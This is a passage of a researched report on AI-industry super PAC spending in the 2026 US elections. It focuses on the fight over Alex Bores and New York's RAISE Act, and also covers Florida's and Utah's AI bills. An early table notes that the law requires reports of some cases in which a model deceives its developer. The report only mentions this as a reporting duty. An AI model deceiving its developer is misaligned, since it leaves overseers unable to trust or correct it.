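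| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments. |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Include theft of a model or failure of its safety controls, if this shows a higher risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
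| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most important provision the legislature gave up was the ban on release. The June text would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a company from offering a model that was too dangerous. Under the final law, each company sets its own safety thresholds in a published framework, and the state can fine it for violating the framework, misleading the public about it or failing to report. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and notes that the final law closely follows California's SB 53.

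Some of the changes made the law stronger. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, with power to write further rules. Large developers must also send that office a regular summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in the models they use internally. The sponsors cited the office and the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, as improvements on California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

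The RAISE Act already allows for a single national standard on incident reporting, which is directly relevant to LTF's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule about as strict as New York's, or stricter, the state office may accept it as a substitute. A developer could then follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of each report.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so none of these duties applied to any company at any point in the campaign.

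### Why LTF chose him

LTF named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, about a month after he entered the race. Moffatt and Vlasto, who run the network, accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, they called the RAISE Act and similar state laws "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" and argued that they would hold the country back and help China take the lead in AI. They also said such bills would leave users exposed to foreign manipulation, though it is unclear how this applies to the RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports.

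Bores, who has a computer science degree, had spent nearly a decade in the technology industry. He answered that if the network's backers were afraid of regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported.

In November Hochul had not yet signed the bill, which still included the ban on release and the $30 million fines. LTF's objection that the act would slow developers down had some merit against that version but much less against the law she approved, and LTF seems to have accepted this. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), the group opposed Bores's original proposal but "acceded to a modified version". Yet more than 98 percent of Think Big's spending against him came after the end of 2025, when Hochul and the legislature had already agreed on the weaker version, so the contents of the RAISE Act cannot explain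 most of the spending.

What Bores might do in Congress explains more of the campaign against him. In February 2026 he published a federal AI plan, which Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) summarized. He proposed independent safety tests for powerful models, mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents, and an "AI dividend" funded by a tax on large AI companies. A few weeks earlier, Vlasto had complained that Bores pushed state bureaucracy "rather than advance serious, national solutions". That was no longer a fair description after Bores published the plan. Both men wanted federal rules but disagreed about how strict they should be.

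The seat was a poor choice for a group that wanted a friendlier vote in Congress. Bores's main rival, Assembly Member Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that such a liberal district was an odd place for a group with Trump-supporting donors to invest. But the race suited a group that wanted to be noticed, because there was no incumbent and Bores was the best-known congressional candidate who had written a state AI law.

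### From state rules to Palantir

Think Big used its first advertisement, in December 2025, to argue that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to an NPR story published by KERA News, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). CNN (2025) contrasted it with an LTF advertisement for a Texas candidate that ran at about the same time, and noted that the New York advertisement relied heavily on the case against state regulation. The campaign was small at this stage. Think Big made $118,350 in independent expenditures in all of 2025, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026).

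By late January, the campaign against Bores had turned to his time at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big spent $326,000 on a television and digital advertisement on the subject. The committee claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE". This was a serious charge in a Manhattan Democratic primary where Bores and most of his rivals were calling for ICE to be abolished.

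Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter and sent similar letters to television stations. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. City & State had earlier reported that his years at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract. It also noted that the controversy over Palantir's immigration work, which Bores gave as his reason for leaving, began well before he left.

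Vlasto did not withdraw the claim. He called on Bores to disclose which products he had worked on and whether Palantir had used them in its work for ICE. Think Big would not have needed to ask if it had known the answers, so the advertisement probably went further than its evidence. The attack also exposed LTF to a charge of hypocrisy, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Vlasto replied, correctly, that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the arm for Republican races, and not to Think Big, but the two committees share leadership and main donors.

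The spending then grew quickly. Axios reported in mid-February that LTF had recently put $1 million into an advertisement on Bores's work at Palantir. On 14 February, Think Big reported in an FEC *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it had spent $1,217,294 on the race since 1 January. It kept spending through March, including a single purchase of $256,692 on 16 March that Transformer recorded. By early June, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* showed $4.17 million spent against Bores. On those figures, roughly half of the final $8.16 million came in the last few weeks before the vote.

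Think Big had changed its message again by early June. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate early that month were about Bores. In one of them, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, referring to the money that groups linked to Anthropic were spending on his behalf.

LTF began with its real objection to Bores and then moved to accusations about his character, most likely because the first argument did not work on Manhattan Democrats. Few of them would have turned against a candidate for supporting AI regulation, but many might over deportations or corporate money.

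### The money on his side

Public First entered the race three months after LTF named its target. Its first purchase was $450,000, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported on 19 February. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had spent about $6 million for Bores by mid-June, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard. The network spent roughly $13 million in total, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. So Public First spent more than half of its money at the very end of the race, when Think Big also spent about half of its own.

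Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* shows that Jobs and Democracy bought television time, newspaper pages, digital billboards and a truck with a mobile billboard between 15 and 18 June. The last purchase it lists against Bores is $70,738 of direct mail on 15 June, eight days before the vote, while his supporters were still buying digital advertisements on 22 June.

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and an investor in Anthropic, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Larsen told the Associated Press that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. The statements Larsen called threats came from the super PAC Leading the Future, not from OpenAI itself.

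Smaller committees also spent money on the race. One that supported only Bores had spent $1.84 million by mid-June, and the Campaign Finance Dashboard lists at least $290,000 in gifts to it from Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic. Another, Guardrails Alliance, reported two purchases worth $285,000 on 18 June.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign, within legal limits. Transformer's early June snapshot shows $186,000 from Anthropic's staff, $73,800 from Google's, and $57,500 from OpenAI's in 21 contributions. OpenAI's president, by contrast, was funding the effort to defeat Bores.

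Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, denied that his group was a tool of Anthropic. He told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from other sources before Anthropic gave its first $20 million. But Bores's rivals still used the claim against him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy who was also running, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". The spending to counter LTF's advertisements therefore also made LTF's last line of attack more credible.

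### Why the published totals differ

News reports' estimates of the cost of the fight range from $21 million to more than $29 million, mostly because reporters counted different groups. The last figure in the table is national.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The LTF and Public First networks only |
| More than $23 million | KERA News | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
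| $27 million | Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* | About $8 million from LTF and $19 million from all the AI safety super PACs |
| More than $29 million | KERA News | All AI and technology groups, for and against Bores |
| $43.3 million | KERA News | AI super PACs in every congressional race in the country |

Think Big's $8.16 million and Public First's roughly $13 million account for the lowest figure, since they add up to a little over $21 million. Larsen's $3.3 million and the smaller committees make up most of the difference between that figure and $27 million. On election night, City & State (2026) cited a Politico count with a slightly lower total, $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him. NPR did not itemize its $29 million, so it is unclear which groups account for the last $2 million.

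The $43.3 million figure comes from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks campaign spending, and does not describe this race. It is easy to confuse with the New York figures because it appears near the top of the same NPR story.

These totals exclude the $10 million that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed in support of Lasher. His contribution had nothing to do with AI, but it is relevant to judging why Bores lost.

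### The result

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Schlossberg was a distant third.

Lasher had worked for Nadler and Bloomberg, and Nadler had picked him as his successor. He and Bores held similar positions on AI. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453* lists Lasher among the many co-sponsors of the RAISE Act. He also supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Such a moratorium would probably cost AI companies far more than having to publish safety plans, yet Think Big spent nothing against him.

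In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies", "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg wrote that Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, whom he had beaten.

Before the vote, Carson said that his group wanted Bores but was comfortable with Lasher, who was "very good on AI issues too", and added, "We win either way." In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy likewise described the contest as one between the author of the RAISE Act and a co-sponsor. If LTF wanted to elect a member of Congress who would vote to override state AI laws, neither front-runner was likely to do so.

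### Whether the money beat Bores

The advertising may have decided the race. Only a few thousand votes separated the two candidates, so even a small effect could have changed the result, and $8 million paid for a lot of hostile advertising. The Associated Press reported that many of Bores's rivals had also taken up LTF's repeated claim that he served OpenAI's competitor. Voters who ignored Think Big's commercials could therefore have heard the same charge from other Democrats in a debate.

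But AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Lasher also had advantages that did not depend on LTF, including Nadler's support and $10 million from Bloomberg, which was more than LTF contributed. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win. Together, Bloomberg's and Think Big's money came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million that AI safety groups spent for Bores.

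LTF did not claim the result as a victory. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that LTF would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, took this as a sign that LTF knew it was not responsible for the defeat. A simpler explanation is that the new nominee had co-sponsored the law LTF had spent seven months condemning, so celebrating would have invited questions about him.

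In his concession speech, Bores blamed his loss on the money spent against him. He said "a handful of oligarchs" had decided to make an example of the race and had spent "over $10 million to do it", about $2 million more than Think Big's filings show. Candidates seldom list their own weaknesses in such speeches, so his explanation may be incomplete.

The advertising may well have lost Bores votes, but it is impossible to tell from the result whether he lost more votes to it than he gained from the response to it. The evidence that it had a decisive effect is weak.

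### Whether the attacks raised him

Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved and that "the backlash from their push" brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. On the day of the primary, Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* reported that the latest polls had Bores level with Lasher. NPR judged that the advertisements, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. Fortune reported in early June that the spending seemed to have lifted his campaign.

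Bores treated the attacks as an asset from the start. In a November 2025 interview with WIRED, he thanked the super PAC for "their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation. Being LTF's first target brought the little-known Assembly member national coverage. Having an opponent with Trump-supporting donors also helped him in a race largely about who would fight Trump hardest.

City & State, however, already described Bores as one of the two front-runners in late January, when Think Big had spent less than half a million dollars against him and Public First had not yet entered the race. If LTF raised his standing, it probably did so mainly through the publicity of November and December, before either side ran most of its advertising. The millions spent later may have done little more than maintain it.

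Other causes could also explain much of the rise. Candidates who begin in single digits in a field of about a dozen often gain as others drop out, and Bores had a legislative record and a base in the district. Calvin's group campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act, so he is not a neutral observer. NPR was more cautious in its election report, carried in WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, than in its story on the spending. It said it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

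Still, this reading has better support than the claim that the spending caused his defeat. LTF's attack drew at least twice as much money in support of Bores as it cost. Larsen said he was responding to the threats, and Public First had been founded to counter LTF. Without the attack, much of that money would probably have gone elsewhere or stayed unspent.

### The message to other lawmakers

A third explanation is that LTF cared less about the seat than about influencing other politicians. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that a major purpose of these super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, similarly told Rogelberg that LTF's message was that anyone who led a push for AI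 regulation without the industry's input would become a target.

This account explains LTF's most puzzling choices, which were to pick a district where the likely alternative held much the same views and to keep spending after it had accepted the amended law. It also explains why LTF did not target Lasher. Attacking every co-sponsor of a popular bill would be expensive and would look like a war on the whole New York legislature. Attacking only the author is cheaper and still warns other lawmakers that voting for an AI law is safe, but writing one and running on it may not be. That warning could matter a great deal, because even a bill with many willing co-sponsors needs someone to draft it and fight for it.

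Kovacevich's version of the message fits Bores poorly in one respect, because Bores had twice sent drafts of his bill to the major developers before introducing it. Legislators who concluded from his case that consulting the industry offered no protection would have one less reason to do it.

Bores and his supporters described the stakes similarly. In an essay a week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote that the race would show whether having a say over AI meant "political destruction". *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that his opponents wanted everyone to know that "standing up for AI regulation is political suicide". These warnings, which also helped Bores raise money, show that people believed in the threat, but they are not evidence that any lawmaker gave way to it.

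LTF's campaign against Bores appears to have deterred few lawmakers who were already committed to AI regulation. LTF announced the campaign in November 2025, before state legislatures met in 2026, yet Illinois went on to pass the first state law requiring outside safety auditors for AI developers. Gounardes joined the Illinois law's author and other legislators behind state AI laws in a letter calling on the leading AI companies to accept an agreement that outsiders would verify, according to a California State Senate press release. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, who criticized AI super PACs during his campaign, won his state senate primary on the same day that Bores lost.

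New York also kept restricting the industry. Its legislature passed a bill, sponsored by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, that would pause new data center projects above 20 megawatts. By mid-July Hochul had instead ordered a narrower pause, with a threshold of 50 megawatts, because her staff thought the bill needed more negotiation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Three weeks after the defeat of Bores, LTF's most prominent opponent, the state was limiting the industry's expansion more tightly than the RAISE Act had.

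These examples are limited because they all involve politicians who had already taken a public position on AI. A threat is most likely to deter politicians who were considering their first AI bill, and if they quietly chose another subject, the record would not show it. After the primary, The New Republic reported a fear that politicians might become even more reluctant to regulate AI. It also quoted a reply from Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who said of regulation, "We need to act yesterday", but the fear was not about candidates willing to say so to a reporter.

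After his defeat, Bores argued that the attempt to make people afraid had failed and that LTF's donors had "learned just how ready people are to push back". He had an interest in saying so, but the spending partly supports his claim. Attacks on him totalled $8 million and support about $19 million, which makes the threat less frightening to other legislators if they can count on similar help. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

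A threat of this kind also has to be renewed. Fairshake, whose method LTF copied, built its reputation by attacking more than one candidate who then lost to an opponent the industry preferred. Think Big attacked only Bores, who lost to a co-sponsor of his own bill. Sledge suggested in October that the New York primary may have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight", and the network's general-election effort was much smaller. The $10.6 million that Think Big spent on other candidates all went to supporting them.

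## State offices: Florida's governor and Utah's Doug Fiefia

Bores sat in a state legislature, but LTF opposed him in a race for Congress. State AI laws depend on races for state office, because legislators write the bills, legislative leaders decide which ones get a vote, and governors sign or veto them. Fortune reported that LTF planned at its launch to support friendly candidates at both the state and national levels. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) said the super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and "punish lawmakers who push them". In its known races for state office, however, the network supported Republicans who already held power or were likely to win it, and its known spending went to helping candidates rather than attacking them.

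### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, was one of the few prominent Republicans who wanted stronger AI regulation. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026), he asked the legislature for an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have given parents controls over how minors use AI and barred AI systems from using a person's likeness without permission. These measures would have protected consumers and children, whereas the RAISE Act places duties on frontier developers.

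The state Senate passed the bill by a wide margin in early March 2026. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Daniel Perez, the Republican state House speaker, then told reporters he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in late April, but the bill failed there too. Florida was left with narrower laws, such as a 2024 requirement for disclaimers on some deceptive AI-made political ads and a 2026 measure meant to keep data centers from raising residents' utility bills.

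On 23 April, about seven weeks after Perez blocked the bill, LTF endorsed him. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026) lists him among the network's first state legislative endorsements. The later endorsement cannot have caused his decision, but it showed other legislative leaders that the network considered him an ally.

Term limits barred DeSantis from running again, so his successor would decide whether to revive his bill. That gave both AI networks a reason to care about the race.

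### The money for Byron Donalds

In February 2026 LTF announced that it would spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from southwest Florida whom President Trump had endorsed early. The money went through American Mission Florida, a state elections committee registered that month. Its chairman is Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County, and its listed address is a Staples office-supply store in Tallahassee. WGCU (2026) reported in April that the committee's only funding was the $3 million LTF gave it on 4 March, and that it had spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds within weeks.

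Reporters at the public radio station WUSF found some of the purchases in federal broadcasting records. According to their Jacksonville Today story, *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026), one Tampa station received about $63,000 for 15-second spots from early March to early April and a similar amount for 30-second spots over the same weeks. LTF did not reply when WUSF asked in July about the rest of the $5 million.

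Axios reported that LTF's transfers from April to June went only to its federal party arms, so they do not account for the missing $2 million. On 17 August, the day before the primary, Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) cited the firm AdImpact's count of "more than $2 million" in LTF advertising for Donalds. The committee had already spent about that much in the spring, so LTF had probably not met its pledge by the time Republicans voted.

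None of the advertisements mentioned AI. They promoted Trump's endorsement, a sensible choice in a Republican primary, but voters could not learn from them what the sponsor wanted from a governor.

### Where Donalds stood

LTF's opponents supported Donalds too. Public First Action, the non-profit at the top of the rival network, began advertising for him in mid-July and had also spent more than $2 million by the eve of the primary. It praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI.

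Both sides could cite Donalds's statements. According to Insurance Journal, he had endorsed a light-touch federal standard, the policy LTF wanted, in private conversations and questionnaires. His wife Erika, a conservative activist, said on television on 8 August that Washington should "get out of the way" of AI companies. But he had also supported DeSantis's approach, publicly and privately, and argued that states needed to protect children. At a press conference in early June, he disagreed with Trump on the subject, saying "I understand what the president wants to accomplish" but adding that it was very hard to get good policy through Congress (BizPac Review, 2026, citing Politico).

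A governor could consistently want one federal rulebook for AI developers and state rules for children's chatbots, and the White House's own March framework left states some room to protect children. But Donalds's argument that states may act because Congress is slow is a problem for LTF, because it also applies to frontier safety, on which Congress had passed no law either.

LTF did not openly reconsider. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in August that Donalds "understands that Florida's future depends on embracing American innovation". Chris Stewart, who runs Public First's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal that states should have a role to play". Donalds's spokesman said the candidate answered only to the people of Florida.

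Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, said the two opposed networks both paid to help elect Donalds because they believe that "money gets you in the room". This fits the evidence better than the idea that either network had found a reliable ally. Donalds was far ahead before either of them advertised, and a group that wants a hearing from the next governor has good reason to support the favorite.

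### The primary and the November result

Donalds won the Republican primary on 18 August against opponents including Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins and the investor James Fishback. *Byron Donalds continues fundraising domination in Florida governor's race* (Rohrer, 2026) reported that Donalds's campaign and political committee held $65.8 million on 1 June. LTF's $3 million in support was less than a twentieth of that.

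The general election was much closer. Donalds led the Democrat, David Jolly, by 50.1 percent to 48.7 when the Associated Press called the race on 3 November (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Trump had carried Florida by 13 points two years earlier. Even with such a narrow margin, LTF's spring advertising probably didn't change the result, because it promoted Donalds's tie to Trump, and by September Donalds had removed pictures of Trump from his campaign website. Donalds also outraised Jolly by more than $150 million (Payne, 2026, *Florida stays red*).

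AI companies had a stake in the November election because of data centers, but it had little to do with the AI Bill of Rights. Jolly proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Donalds wanted construction to continue as long as local communities made the decision and developers paid the utility costs. Earlier in the year, some of his Republican rivals had accused him of being too friendly to data centers, and he responded with an ad promising that developers who did not protect Floridians' "pocketbooks" would not build.

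Donalds is due to take office on 5 January 2027. His win kept out a candidate who wanted to pause the industry's building projects, but Donalds has said he sympathizes with DeSantis's bill.

### Utah's AI transparency bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, was in a position much like Bores's. He had worked at Google, where he managed a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told the Associated Press that he came away believing large technology companies cared about making money, "not doing right for the human race". In 2026 he sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act.

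The bill covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) sets out its main duties, the heaviest of which fell on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue:

- They would have to publish a safety plan.
- If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, they would also have to publish a child protection plan.
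- They would have to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days.

The bill would have given employees who reported safety concerns a right to sue. Apart from the child protection plan, it closely resembles California's SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and 15-day deadline.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it, Axios reported. According to a source familiar with the talks, they proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and one official said there was nothing Fiefia could do to satisfy him. The letter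 contained no legal argument, although Trump's executive order two months earlier had set out plans to fight state AI laws in court.

Supporters responded with digital billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser (Axios, *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill*, 2026), but the bill had not passed when the legislative session ended on 6 March. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that had campaigned for the bill, blamed a "mid-session attack memo from the White House". The timing supports her account, since the bill had met no opposition in committee and failed soon after the letter. The Associated Press reported that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri also stalled because the administration resisted them.

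The pressure on Fiefia therefore came from the federal government. Accounts of the bill's defeat do not describe LTF as involved, although the network would have welcomed the outcome.

### Fiefia's campaign and LTF's endorsement

Fiefia was already challenging a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary. He made AI a central subject of his campaign, told voters it was "going to be our biggest fight", and, according to Axios, criticized AI super PACs and the money of "tech oligarchs". He said he agreed with much of Trump's tax policy but that the administration was wrong to want "zero regulations on AI".

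McCay thought the bill deserved to fail, telling the Associated Press that it went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". The bill did go well beyond child safety, but his second claim is hard to reconcile with its thresholds, which would have exempted start-ups from its main duties.

On 23 April LTF endorsed McCay, the only Utahn on its list, siding against Fiefia, the author of a state AI bill. There is no evidence that the network also spent money on the race. Deseret News (2026), in its June account of AI money in Utah, reported that Think Big had reserved $450,000 of television time for Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress, but mentioned no LTF spending on the state Senate. Neither the Associated Press nor the Salt Lake Tribune reported any in their stories on the contest. Fiefia's campaign against AI money seems to have been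 about the industry's role in politics generally, and he faced nothing like the advertising that Bores did.

Fiefia won on 23 June by 69.5 percent to 30.5. McCay lost despite LTF's endorsement, but AI policy probably did not decide the race. McCay gave other reasons for his loss in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026): anger at incumbents over gas and food prices, rising property taxes, and his sponsorship of about $1 billion in subsidies for professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. A lobbyist quoted in the same story thought McCay had lost conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, also mentioned the flag in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), along with Fiefia's energy and his popularity in the part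 of the district he already represented.

Fiefia said the issues he heard about most were affordability, growth and protecting children online. His AI work probably helped him on the last. The safest conclusion is that a Republican in a conservative state could defy Trump on AI, attack the industry's political spending and still win easily.

Fiefia is now a senator-elect and has said he will keep working on the same issues. Whether a new version of HB 286 would survive depends on Congress. In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast noted that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from setting their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would have exempted state rules that protect minors, so Utah could have kept HB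 286's child protection plan but not most of the bill's other provisions. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand.

### The other state contests

Austin Jenkins of the news service State Affairs wrote the broadest survey of AI money in state elections, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). He found in August that LTF was "mostly" active in congressional races. Beyond Florida, he gives an amount for only one state contest, the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, which state Senate President Ty Masterson won with $800,000 in support from LTF.

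| Contest | LTF's known involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Florida | Pledged $5 million for Byron Donalds and sent $3 million to a state committee | Won the primary and the general election |
| Governor of Kansas | Spent $800,000 for Ty Masterson | Won the Republican primary |
| Utah Senate, District 18 | Endorsed Dan McCay, with no reported spending | Lost the primary to Doug Fiefia |
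| Legislative seats in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania and Texas | Endorsed 17 Republicans, with no amounts announced | Varied by seat |

All 18 candidates LTF endorsed are Republicans, and none comes from New York, California, Illinois or Ohio, the four states where LTF had said it would start work. The first three went on to have the strongest frontier AI laws in the country. LTF told The Hill in April that a Democratic list would follow soon, but Jenkins still reported only the Republicans in August. A group trying to change votes in the legislatures most likely to regulate AI would have needed Democratic allies in New York, California and Illinois.

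It instead endorsed people who control what reaches a vote, including Perez, Michigan House Speaker Matt Hall, and Masterson, who led the Kansas Senate. A presiding officer can stop a bill without changing anyone's mind about it, as Perez did, so an ally in that post is more useful to the industry than several ordinary members.

### Meta's and Google's money

Much of what news stories call AI money in state races did not come from LTF. Jenkins cites an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, that more than $20 million had reached state-level races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. LTF's known share is $3.8 million, counting the full $3 million it sent to Florida.

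Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state-level candidates in California, Illinois, Texas and other states, according to a New York Times report that Jenkins cites. Meta and Google together set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for candidates to the California legislature.

In Texas, a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, the Texas Tribune reported. American Mission was the biggest AI-related spender in the state's congressional primaries over the same period. LTF endorsed two candidates for the Texas legislature, but its reported spending in the state was on congressional races.

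Meta announced a California super PAC the day after LTF's launch and soon added a national one for state candidates. Brian Baker, one of the strategists running the national group, said, "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future", according to an article carried by Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers. Meta was thus paying to elect friendlier state legislators, whereas LTF mainly wanted a federal law that would matter more than who sat in the state legislatures.

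### What state records leave out

These sums are less certain than the federal ones. FEC reports show that LTF gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, but the committee's own purchases appear in Florida's records, and every state has its own forms and deadlines. National totals therefore tend to omit such spending. OpenSecrets used federal filings to count $23.5 million for the network, and KERA News, which quoted that figure in the summer, mentioned the Florida committee separately.

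A federal super PAC can also buy advertising directly in a state race. The FEC's rules on independent expenditures cover only federal candidates, so the committee reports these payments as ordinary disbursements, and tallies of spending for and against each candidate can easily omit them.

Non-profits create a larger gap because their donors can stay secret. Public First Action, for example, paid for its own advertisements in the Florida governor's race. The Tech Oversight Project began collecting the advertisements themselves to fill some of the gaps, and by August it had more than 175 for federal and state candidates. The collection is enough to show that a group was active in a race, but not that it stayed out of one. In Fiefia's race, the absence of any reported LTF spending is good evidence that LTF ran no large advertising campaign, because one in a single state Senate district would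 have been hard to hide from local reporters and a candidate who was looking for it. A modest donation to his opponent would have been much easier to overlook.

### Whether the network punished state lawmakers

Stan's phrase describes what happened to Bores, but not LTF's known conduct in elections for state office. In those races, the network endorsed a rival to one author of an AI bill and helped a candidate for governor who had publicly supported state rules. A single White House letter had a far greater effect on Fiefia's bill than LTF had on Fiefia.

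Zac Moffatt, who helps run LTF, and Hunt, its spokesman, described the states' role in AI policy somewhat differently. In April Moffatt said that states "play a critical role in getting this right". In August Hunt told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level and that it was "very difficult" to protect people and encourage innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". The network's spending matches Hunt's account. The $3.8 million it is known to have put into state races is less than half of what it spent against Bores alone. A preemption law like the one it wanted would have overridden bills such as HB 286 without the network having to defeat any state legislators.

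## Congressional primaries: backing allies in both parties

Only Congress could pass the preemption law LTF wanted, and most of the network's election money went to congressional races. Because the law could not pass the Senate without Democratic votes, the network sought allies in both parties. Josh Vlasto told Axios in May 2026 that LTF was building "a broad coalition of policymakers" for a national framework.

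Citation Needed puts the network's spending over the whole election cycle at $18.8 million in support of Republicans and $10.6 million in support of Democrats. More than a quarter of the Republican money went to supporting one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina. Without that spending, the Republican total is $13.6 million and the split is close to even. The network spent no money opposing Republicans.

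### Why it spent in primaries

The two parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums before the general election because they concentrate on battleground districts in November, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*. Single-issue groups therefore face less competition in primaries. When Axios did its count, eight of the 12 biggest outside spenders in House primaries belonged to the AI industry, the cryptocurrency industry or pro-Israel organizations.

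Open seats offer a super PAC the most influence per dollar, since there is no incumbent with an established name, and the winner may hold the seat for years. Texas had many open seats in 2026, after several incumbents retired and Republicans redrew the district map, and the Texas Tribune found that American Mission concentrated on these contests. In the 10th district, it spent about $750,000 on advertising that supported Chris Gober, nearly half of the total spent on such ads.

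The two AI networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count. Of that, $21.3 million went to the fight over Bores and $29.4 million to all other races combined.

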